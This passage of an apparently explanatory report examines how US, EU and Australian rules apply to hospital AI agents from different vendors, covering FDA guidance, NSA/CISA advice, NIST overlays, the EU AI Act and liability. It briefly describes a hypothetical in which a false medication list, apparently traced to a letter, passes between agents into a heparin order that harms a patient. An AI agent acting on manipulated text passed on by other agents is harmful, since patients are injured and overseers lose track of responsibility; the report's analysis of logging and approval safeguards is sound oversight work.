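The FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, last revised in February 2026, also recommends that manufacturers analyze likely attacks, enable devices to log security events, and show how a device would withstand an attack that could harm several patients at once. These measures would be useful for a pump that sends readings to an agent, but the guidance doesn't cover how the hospital should secure the agent.

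The device agent could count as a medical device. US law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, but not software that analyzes signals from patient monitors. A company selling an agent that uses such signals to propose pump settings may therefore need FDA approval. It is less clear whether a hospital would need approval for an agent it builds for its own use.

### Advice from security agencies and NIST

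NSA (2026) and CISA (2026), the two US agencies that co-wrote the joint guidance on agentic AI, announced it at the end of April and the start of May. Its most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out all four invented agents, since each reads PHI.

The same guidance recommends that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that both several agents and a person approve high-stakes ones. For agents that share one medication list, its separate advice to check critical facts against multiple sources would help more, provided the sources were independent.

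NIST has published little relative to the number of its projects. SP 800-53 is its catalogue of security controls for information systems, and an "overlay" adapts those controls to a particular use. A NIST concept paper proposed overlays for single agents and multi-agent systems, but the annotated outline NIST released in January 2026 was for a different use, predictive AI. In the next update on its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page, in October, NIST announced a new name for the project but no finished overlay for agents.

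NIST also runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It asked for information on threats to agents by March 9 and for comments on a concept paper about agent identity and authorization by April 2, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST also planned listening sessions with the health-care sector. These are early steps toward a standard that hospitals could include in their contracts.

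Even where NIST's work is not binding, a 2021 US law requires HHS to consider whether an organization has followed recognized security practices, including NIST's, when deciding on HIPAA penalties.

### EU duties and their new dates

A clinical agent could fall under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules in two ways. It could be a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. This covers much of the software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Or it could have a use that the act lists as high-risk, such as triaging emergency patients. An agent that only reschedules appointments would probably fall into neither group.

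The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Systems must be able to log events automatically, and both the provider and the hospital must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum would be too short for a case like Michigan Medicine's, where improper access lasted about two years.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively. EU data protection and medical device laws already apply.

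### When agents come from different vendors

Suppose one company supplies the intake agent, another supplies the ordering agent, and the EHR vendor supplies the pharmacy agent. After the patient bleeds, each company could show that its agent worked as designed. Each could also point out that the hospital had chosen not to require confirmation of changes to the list, and that a doctor had signed the order.

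None of these texts settles how to divide responsibility in such a case. HIPAA requires a contract with each vendor that handles PHI and makes the vendor responsible for its own safeguards, but it doesn't require that the vendors' logs can be combined. The security agencies advise organizations to define legal accountability for their agents but don't suggest how to divide it.

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. That requirement would cover a company that supplies the language model inside the ordering agent. The requirement fits the relationship between the intake and ordering agents poorly, because neither is a component of the other and they may be connected only through the medication list. A company or hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk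 system can become its legal provider, but it is unclear whether connecting two agents through a shared record counts as a substantial modification.

The EU's new product liability directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If two companies are liable for the same injury, the patient can claim full compensation from either. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume its product was defective if the company doesn't comply. That would give vendors a reason to keep usable logs. The directive leaves open how a court would judge a doctor's signature on a draft based on a false list.

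In Australia, the National AI Centre's *When AI agents interact* advises organizations to assume that an attack, manipulation or incompatibility is possible when their agents connect to those of anonymous parties. It recommends limiting what an agent can access and using agreed standards for connections. It refers readers to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) for more specific controls. A hospital may not know who wrote the text that its vendors' agents pass on, even though it usually knows the vendors.

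Contracts could settle some of these questions before an incident. The hospital could require every vendor to use the same task numbers and synchronized clocks, keep logs for the same period, and hand them over within a set number of days. If the intake agent's vendor deleted its logs after 30 days while the others kept theirs for a year, the only missing evidence could be the letter that led to the heparin order.
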